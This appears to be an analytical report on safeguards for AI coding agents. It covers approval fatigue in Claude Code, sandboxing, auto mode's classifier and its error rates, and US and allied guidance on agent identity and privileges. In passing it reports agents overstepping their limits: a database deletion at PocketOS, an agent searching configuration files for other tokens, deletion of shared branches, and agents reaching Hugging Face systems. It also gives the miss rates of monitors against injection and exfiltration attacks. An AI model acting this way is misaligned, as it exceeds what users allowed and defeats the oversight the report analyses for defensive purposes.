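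Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither post states how many prompts or users its figure covers. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97. Measuring attention requires showing people commands they should refuse.

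In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving the command had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

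These numbers show how little an approval can mean. Suppose that 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that people approve 97% of the safe commands and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. The chance that an approved command is dangerous is then

(0.001 × 0.864) ÷ (0.001 × 0.864 + 0.999 × 0.97) ≈ 0.00089

This is about 11% lower than the chance for a command that nobody looked at. For someone who has already answered 50 prompts, the reduction is about 2%. The company's records would still show that a person had approved every step.

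People learn to approve prompts faster largely because clicking "yes" usually has no bad consequences. Reading every command carefully takes time and rarely makes a difference, and a person who approves a bad command may not find out until much later.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so engineers at a company might catch more than 13.6%. But the decline over a session fits what Anthropic had seen among its users. Users also object more often when asked to approve something larger, and they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Some presumably want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people notice danger, but it suggests that they read the plans.

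Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python to run any code, which is nearly the same thing. It doesn't say whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Either way, a company that relies on prompts as its main safeguard may find that its developers have already turned most of them off.

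### How approval habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work Claude Code does between starting and stopping.

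Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was more skeptical and concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The curves may also partly reflect who stays, since people who reach 750 sessions probably trusted the product more than those who quit after ten.

The reasons for interrupting make it doubtful that this supervision replaces approval. Anthropic's own model classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Most of the reasons have little to do with preventing damage. Interruptions can also come too late. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and even an attentive observer might not have understood the command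 before it finished.

Anthropic has since become more cautious about this kind of supervision. In *How we contain Claude across products*, it calls the method fallible, because users have to be technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off track. This gets harder as agents write more complicated commands, and harder still when several agents work at once.

### The sandbox

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced a sandbox for shell commands. The sandbox uses operating system features to let a command change files only in the working directory and connect only to approved internet addresses. The same limits apply to any program the command starts. Both limits are necessary because an agent with free network access could send out private files, and an agent that could change any file might be able to remove the network limit.

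Commands can normally run without a prompt inside these boundaries. If a command needs something outside them, the user gets a prompt for that exception only. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of employees or sessions behind this figure. Its engineers may also need unusual addresses or folders more or less often than other companies' developers.

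The sandbox takes more work to set up than prompts do. Somebody has to configure it for each new capability, and work that needs the network or the rest of the machine can't run inside it. It also doesn't block harmful actions within its boundaries, so an agent can still ruin the files in the working directory, though developers can usually recover any they have saved in version control.

Approved addresses leave a bigger gap. A sandbox like this would have stopped the PocketOS agent from contacting Railway unless someone had approved Railway's address. A developer who manages web domains at Railway might well have approved it, and the sandbox would then have allowed the deletion. Anthropic now recommends treating approval of an address as permission to use every function available there.

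Claude Code's web version keeps real credentials outside the sandbox. To upload code, the agent contacts a separate service using a limited credential. The service checks that the upload is going to the right branch (a line of work within the project) and only then adds the real token, which the agent never receives.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode arrived as a preview on 24 March 2026 and became generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It deals with each action in this order:

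1. Claude Code applies the user's and the company's rules. It sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to let any code run.
2. It allows most actions that only read, and most file edits in the working directory.
3. A second model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

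The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent's arguments therefore can't influence its decision, and text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. Given only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

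The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

Auto mode mainly checks whether the user authorized an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent deleted branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, which closely resembles PocketOS, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The default rules block that too, along with production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to access rights.

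A user can lift many of these blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent will overwrite. Users can also forbid an action in the conversation, for example by writing "don't push", but the prohibition may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any prohibition that must stay in force.

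Auto mode conflicts with Surapani and colleagues' principle that a model's output should never be the authorization decision itself. A classifier separate from the agent makes the decision and software enforces it, but the classifier is still a model and will sometimes be wrong.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic has published several error rates, each from a different set of actions.

| Actions tested | Number | Result |
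|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% wrongly allowed |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% wrongly allowed |
| Dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% wrongly allowed |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not stated | 7% wrongly allowed |

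The 17% miss rate seems the most relevant to ordinary work, because the actions came from real sessions in which the agent was trying to help. With only 52 actions, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic chose to accept some of these misses to reduce wrongful blocks. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to about a twentieth of that rate and made misses about two and a half times as common.

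The later tests in the table used different actions, so the results don't show a steady improvement. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provides a better comparison. After Apollo attacked the classifier and Anthropic made changes, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

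In the study of paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding a hurried person to auto mode would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 13.6% of all the commands, so multiplying the two error rates as if they were independent would underestimate how many commands get past both.

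Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people may choose manual approval for riskier work and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it examined.

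Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test three Claude models against prompt injection. In auto mode, all 720 attempts against each model failed. The average success rate was only 0.09% in bypass mode, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. The automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made a larger difference with GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

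Wrongful blocks seem to cause little trouble. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the payroll company Gusto found at least one block, correct or mistaken, in roughly 10% of its sessions. Cursor, whose coding agent PocketOS used, has a similar feature and reports that about 7% of chats are interrupted. Anthropic also says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but teams that adopt new features early may already have been more productive.

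### Predicting what the user would answer

Auto mode judges what the user has authorized. Another approach predicts which answer the user would give. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States through the survey site Prolific and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant made 20 decisions about sharing data with tools for travel, banking, health and other purposes. They could share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always. In five of the 20 decisions, the assistant asked for data it didn't need.

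The prediction system gives a language model the user's earlier decisions as examples and combines this with the choices of similar users. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% when limited to high-confidence predictions. With no history for a user, it was right 66.9% of the time, and decisions from one to four earlier requests improved this by 10.8%. Individual users were fairly consistent within areas such as entertainment, but less so within finance, shopping and travel.

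These figures measure agreement with the user, who may be wrong, and a system that copies users' decisions will also copy their mistakes. No participant gave appropriate permissions for every type of data, and oversharing was much more common than undersharing. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary and participants believed it, they shared the data about 78% of the time.

The problem would be worse for Claude Code's prompts. Users approve 97% of them, so a program that always answered "yes" would predict their decisions with 97% accuracy but never stop anything. Accuracy is therefore a poor standard for an automatic approver, and its error rate on harmful actions matters much more. Wu and colleagues studied only data sharing, where people's preferences legitimately differ. For example, whether an assistant may tell a hotel a user's date of birth is partly up to that user.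 Permission to delete a shared database should not depend on one user's preferences.

Zhou and Zhang describe an approval as an explicit confirmation by a user or reviewer. By that definition, a prediction can help software decide when to ask, but it isn't an approval. They cite Janus, a system that applies the user's standing rules first and passes the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user.

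### A thousand actions

In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions that would each need approval in Manual mode. H of them are harmful, and half of those are irreversible. Another 8 are irreversible but harmless, such as sending a correct email to a customer. This is close to the rate in Anthropic's autonomy study, where a model judged 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls to be irreversible.

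The company can check the actions in several ways:

- A hurried person spends 15 seconds on every action and stops 14% of the harmful ones, about as many as the paid testers did.
- A careful person spends two minutes on every action and stops 90% of the harmful ones.
- A careful person reviews only the irreversible actions, and everything else runs.
- An automatic approver misses 17% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. A person spends two minutes on each block.
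- A careful person reviews the irreversible actions, and the automatic approver handles the rest.

The 90% is a guess, since none of Anthropic's studies measured careful reviewers. Two minutes per block is a pessimistic estimate because the agent usually finds another way without asking anyone.

If H is 10, the automatic approver correctly blocks 8.3 harmful actions and wrongly blocks about 4 harmless ones. A person spends about 25 minutes on these 12.3 blocks, and 1.7 harmful actions get through. The table gives the minutes of human waiting and the average number of harmful actions that get through for three values of H.

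| Method | H = 1 | H = 10 | H = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried person, every action | 250 min, 0.86 | 250 min, 8.6 | 250 min, 43 |
| Careful person, every action | 2,000 min, 0.1 | 2,000 min, 1 | 2,000 min, 5 |
| Careful person, irreversible actions only | 17 min, 0.55 | 26 min, 5.5 | 66 min, 27.5 |
| Automatic approver | 10 min, 0.17 | 25 min, 1.7 | 91 min, 8.5 |
| Careful person for irreversible actions, automatic approver for the rest | 26 min, 0.14 | 42 min, 1.4 | 115 min, 6.8 |

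Hurriedly approving everything is a poor choice for any H because it takes more than four hours and still lets most of the harm through. The automatic approver would let through only 3 of 10 harmful actions, even with a miss rate near the top of the plausible range.

Asking only about irreversible actions does poorly in the table, but most of the harm it lets through can be undone. With H at 10, it lets through 0.5 irreversible harmful actions, compared with 0.85 for the automatic approver. The combined method also lets through 0.5 and catches most of the reversible harm, but it takes 17 more minutes than the automatic approver alone. It depends on software correctly recognizing irreversible actions, which the example assumes.

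The value of careful review depends heavily on how common harmful actions are. When H is 10, reviewing everything carefully prevents 0.7 more harmful actions than the automatic approver and takes about 33 hours longer, or about 47 hours for each additional harmful action prevented. That figure falls to about 9 hours when H is 50 and rises to about 474 when H is 1. A company that lost a production database could easily lose more than 47 hours of work, but most harmful actions are much less serious. If an agent took 50 harmful actions in every 1,000, reducing its permissions would make more sense than hiring reviewers.

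When harm is rare, most blocks are false alarms. With H at 1, about five in six blocked actions are harmless. A person who reviews blocked actions might start approving them out of habit, and the original problem would return on a smaller scale.

When nobody is at the keyboard, the delay is also longer than the minutes spent answering. An agent that asks a question at midnight may wait eight hours for an answer that takes two minutes to give. This is a good reason to settle the permissions before the work starts, or to let the agent continue with other parts of the task while it waits.

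### Fixed boundaries or review of each consequential step

Anthropic's main argument for fixed boundaries is that they limit the damage whatever the cause. A sandbox works the same way whether the agent misunderstood the task, followed a hidden instruction or received a careless request from its user. It also works as well on the thousandth action as on the first, whereas classifiers and people will always miss something.

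Boundaries also don't require the user to understand the action. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders and connections it is given. Anthropic chose a fixed boundary because it didn't think office workers should have to judge shell commands. One drawback is that the customer's usual security software can't monitor what happens inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to rely on logs they retrieve afterwards.

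But much of the valuable work in a company, such as releasing software, paying suppliers or changing customer records, involves steps that any tight boundary would block. A boundary that permits these steps usually permits mistaken versions of them too.

The classifier's errors are the best argument for asking a person about these steps. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Asking the user a single question would settle what they meant.

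Approval prompts work only if they are rare and easy to understand. Approving a plan or a named payment is closer to the decisions people already make at work than approving a long shell command. The reviewer also needs enough time and knowledge to refuse. A consequential step may contain many small actions, and asking about each one would bring back approval fatigue.

Companies can combine the two approaches in Claude Code. Ask rules still produce a prompt in auto mode, so a company could require one before every code upload and let the sandbox and classifier handle routine work. Rules for shell commands match only the command's text, so the most serious actions may be better handled through a separate tool from a connected service. If the company sets that tool to "ask", and the setting reaches the session, Claude Code prompts on every call, even in bypass mode.

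When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The default doesn't enforce this advice, so a company that wants it enforced has to write ask rules or keep production credentials away from the agent.

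## Official guidance and what organisations report doing

Anthropic leaves companies to decide whether a person must review high-stakes changes, and governments have so far done much the same. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity centers of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice.

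Keeping agents to low-risk tasks is hard because an agent can do damage far outside its task. The PocketOS agent was doing routine work in a staging environment when it deleted the production database. The six agencies don't seem to expect everyone to follow their advice, since they also recommend approval procedures for high-stakes actions.

### What the six agencies recommend

The agencies want developers to give each agent its own identity, backed by its own keys or certificates. They advise organizations to keep a registry of trusted agents, tie each identity to authorized roles, refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and periodically compare the registry with the agents that are running. Microsoft Entra only partly fits this advice, because agents created from the same blueprint share that blueprint's credentials.

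A registry of agents is different from an inventory of what each agent can reach. The guidance doesn't explicitly call for such an inventory, although Larry Kovalsky, an engineering director at the security vendor Netskope, presents it as the core instruction. Its closest advice is to tie identities to roles, keep an approved list of tools, and audit changes in privileges. An organization could do all three and still not know what an agent can reach, for example because the agent inherits permissions that its Entra record doesn't show.

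Kovalsky's version is arguably better advice than the original. He wants organisations to update the inventory continuously, because an agent's access tends to grow after approval. He also wants an enforcement point that can narrow an agent's access without waiting for the next scheduled review.

The agencies recommend limiting an agent's privileges to the exact resources, operations and timeframes it needs. Credentials should expire when the job is complete, and an agent should lose any extra access for a subtask as soon as the subtask ends. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. Some of these measures depend on the services that agents connect to. For example, Railway's customers can't limit a token to exact operations because Railway doesn't offer such tokens.

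The agencies also want a central policy service to check every request. In one of their scenarios, a customer support agent has broad access and relies on permission decisions made at startup. An attacker compromises a scheduling component from another vendor, uses those startup decisions to call sensitive account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request would catch access that someone had withdrawn after startup, but not a permission that was too broad from the start.

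The agencies say people should approve high-impact actions in advance, such as system resets, deletions of critical records and outgoing network traffic. The organisation, not the agent, decides which actions need approval, after rating them by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies suggest that several agents jointly approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Agreement between agents may be worth less than it appears, because agents that run the same model or read the same hostile text can make the same mistake.

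The guidance does not discuss approval fatigue. If an organisation followed the advice on outgoing traffic literally, an agent that browses the web would trigger approval prompts constantly.

### A patching agent that could delete logs

Another scenario shows how the recommendations could work as layers. An organisation gives an agent broad write access to files on its computers so the agent can install security patches. A malicious insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow both, no matter who asks.

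At the system layer, the organization could have limited the agent to the files that patches change, or stopped all agents from writing to logs. At the agent layer, checking the insider's own rights would have blocked the deletion. The agencies also recommend requiring a person to approve every request to delete logs.

Stopping agents from writing to logs seems the best of these measures, because it takes no judgment and a patching agent rarely has a good reason to delete logs. Limiting the agent to particular files would prevent more kinds of damage but needs more maintenance, because a patch may change a file that nobody expected it to change.

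### Whether any of it is binding

The agencies word their advice as recommendations, and a disclaimer says the material is general and excludes liability for losses. The guidance doesn't support Kovalsky's claim that knowing what an agent can reach is now "a named federal security requirement". He has a better case when he says that an executive order, EO 14028, and a White House budget office memorandum, M-22-09, already require federal agencies, in principle, to keep verifying access instead of approving it once.

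Recommendations can still become requirements in other ways. In a note to clients, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands to increase, partly through US government procurement, and advises companies to keep records of how they reduced their risks. Companies that sell to the government may therefore later find some of the same advice in their contracts.

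### NIST's questions and its ten tenets

In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, began by asking how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). It also asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and how to decide whether a user may see an answer an agent put together from several sources. For example, an employee might be entitled to see a sales total but not the customer records behind it.

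The paper proposed a project to test existing standards on agents inside organizations. The candidate standards include OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs. The first stage excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received over 600 formal responses.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, drew on those responses to warn against five practices: sharing credentials with agents, giving them long-lived keys or tokens, granting broad access, running them under local user accounts, and relying too heavily on human approval. The post recommends OAuth extensions that describe permissions in more detail than ordinary scopes do, and others that pass limits along a chain of agents. In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting access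 tokens.

Unlike the joint guidance, the post treats approval fatigue as a serious problem. It compares agents that ask too often to attackers who send login prompts until the victim approves one. It also describes a less obvious problem. MCP lets an agent ask its user for further information during a task, and the agent could use the same channel to ask for a password. It could then act as the user, and limits on its own account would no longer help.

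NIST mentions "flight plans" as one way to reduce approval prompts. A person approves a set of actions before the agent starts, instead of approving each action as it comes up. This is promising, given that Claude Code's users reject far more plans than single actions. But the plan has to be broad enough to cover unexpected actions, or the agent will keep asking for approval.

NIST suggests a sandbox, like the one in Claude Code, for agents that run on employees' own machines. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* recounts a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident is evidence that permission layers depend on the security of the boundary beneath them.

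In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST's newer pages use the term "SI agents" because a September executive order told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), the tenets treat each agent as having its own identity, which an organisation can trace to whoever launched the agent. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should intervene when the stakes are higher.

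The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for deterministic access decisions, so that the same facts always give the same answer. The six agencies are less strict. They too recommend a central policy service, but they also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy. That agent could catch problems the rules don't cover, as Claude Code's classifier does, but it shouldn't be able to approve anything the rules forbid.

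NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten tenets. Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion about their own eight requirements. NIST plans to demonstrate working systems in its laboratories and then publish a practice guide detailing how to build them. In a November talk, Galluzzo still described the project as planned. On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE invites comments on a rolling basis.

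### What the documents leave to the organization

The joint guidance and NIST's publications agree on most points, and leave similar decisions open.

| Subject | Joint guidance | NIST | What the organization decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Own keys or certificates, and a registry | Separate identity, traceable to whoever launched the agent | Who is responsible for each agent |
| Privileges | Exact resources, operations and timeframes | Minimal, temporary and revocable access | What each task needs |
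| Access decisions | A central check on every request | Deterministic, and separate from the agent's own choices | What the rules allow |
| Human approval | Before high-impact actions | When the stakes rise, but not too often | Which actions qualify, and who reviews them |
| Records | Logs that agents cannot write to | Tamper-evident records that the agent cannot alter | How much to keep, and who reads it |

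The agencies also refer readers to the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a software security nonprofit's list of risks, which includes identity and privilege abuse. Kovalsky uses OWASP's term "least agency" for restricting an agent to a fixed set of tools and data sources. The tool list in the refund example is this kind of restriction, but it still allowed large refunds and customer exports, so least agency doesn't replace limits on amounts, records and users.

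The hardest decision in the table is what access each task needs. The agencies tell organisations to grant the minimum but give no method for finding it. Progent and similar systems try to determine it with a model, but still allow a good deal of unnecessary access. For now, an organisation that follows the official advice has to write most of its limits by hand.

People also disagree about how well existing identity standards and procedures will work for agents. NIST regards today's identity standards as the foundation. Biometric Update reports that the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry body, tried to extend its risk framework for human identities to agents but found that it needed a separate one. Agents can exist for only seconds, for instance, and people can copy them in large numbers. Both views can be right, because OAuth can carry a narrow permission for an agent as well as for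 a person, but a company's procedures for hiring, annual reviews and departures don't suit an account that lasts ten seconds.

### Two officials on human oversight

At a Washington conference on 21 October, US officials disagreed about human approval for AI agents (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that the "human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let the tools work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

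A rough calculation supports Rojas. Suppose 1,000 employees each have an agent that takes 100 actions a day. Reviewing all 100,000 actions for 15 seconds each would take about 417 hours, or 52 people working eight-hour days. If 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's autonomy study, reviewing only those for two minutes each would take about 27 hours, or three to four people. Many agencies could afford to review only the irreversible actions, while reviewing every action for 15 seconds would leave reviewers little time to understand what they were checking.

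Monitoring would come too late to stop a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS, even with the "kill switch" that Felipe Fernandez of the security vendor Fortinet Federal recommended to the same audience. Rojas's approach therefore depends mainly on restricting the agent's privileges. He said he wouldn't want to give an agent his own privileges or roles.

The two positions may be closer than they sound, because "in the loop" can mean approving every step or only the important ones, and Phogat didn't specify which. CBP also has reason to be more cautious, since Phogat was worried about personal and law enforcement information leaving the agency's networks, and nobody can undo a leak. An agency could address much of both concerns by requiring approval whenever an AI agent sends data outside the agency's networks and monitoring the agent's other actions.

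### What federal IT leaders report

A survey from May 2026 gives some idea of how far US agencies have got. Market Connections, a research firm, asked 275 IT and security leaders in civilian and defense agencies, and Netskope paid for it. Kovalsky, who works for Netskope, reports three results:

- 78% agreed that agencies should manage AI agents and tools within a zero trust environment, in which systems keep verifying access instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network.
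- 24% reported high or complete visibility into AI activity that goes through APIs, which is how agents usually act.
- 11% reported that AI was fully integrated into their zero trust architecture.

Kovalsky concludes that agencies agree on the goal but can't yet see what their agents are doing. That is plausible. If the 275 were a random sample, the 24% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so sampling error alone wouldn't overturn the conclusion.

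The survey questions are a bigger problem. Respondents could easily agree that AI agents shouldn't be exceptions to a security policy, so the 78% is weak evidence of what anyone would pay for or put up with. The 11% could include both agencies that have neglected their agents and agencies that have hardly any. Kovalsky also describes these figures as shares of agencies, but the survey asked individuals, several of whom may have worked for the same agency.

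Self-reports are especially weak evidence about access. Leaders who can't see what agents can reach can't report how much of that access is excessive, and those who report complete visibility may not know about agents that staff run on their own logins. The study by Oso and Cyera avoided this problem by counting permissions and their use, but it covered human workers. Vendors also choose which questions to ask and which answers to publish, and Netskope sells products for monitoring this kind of traffic.

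Kovalsky gives no figures for how many agents have standing access, how many exceed what anyone approved, or how often a person reviews their actions. An agency could find out part of this by asking the owners of ten agents what each agent can reach, then comparing the answers with the permissions in the agents' tokens and the activity in their logs.
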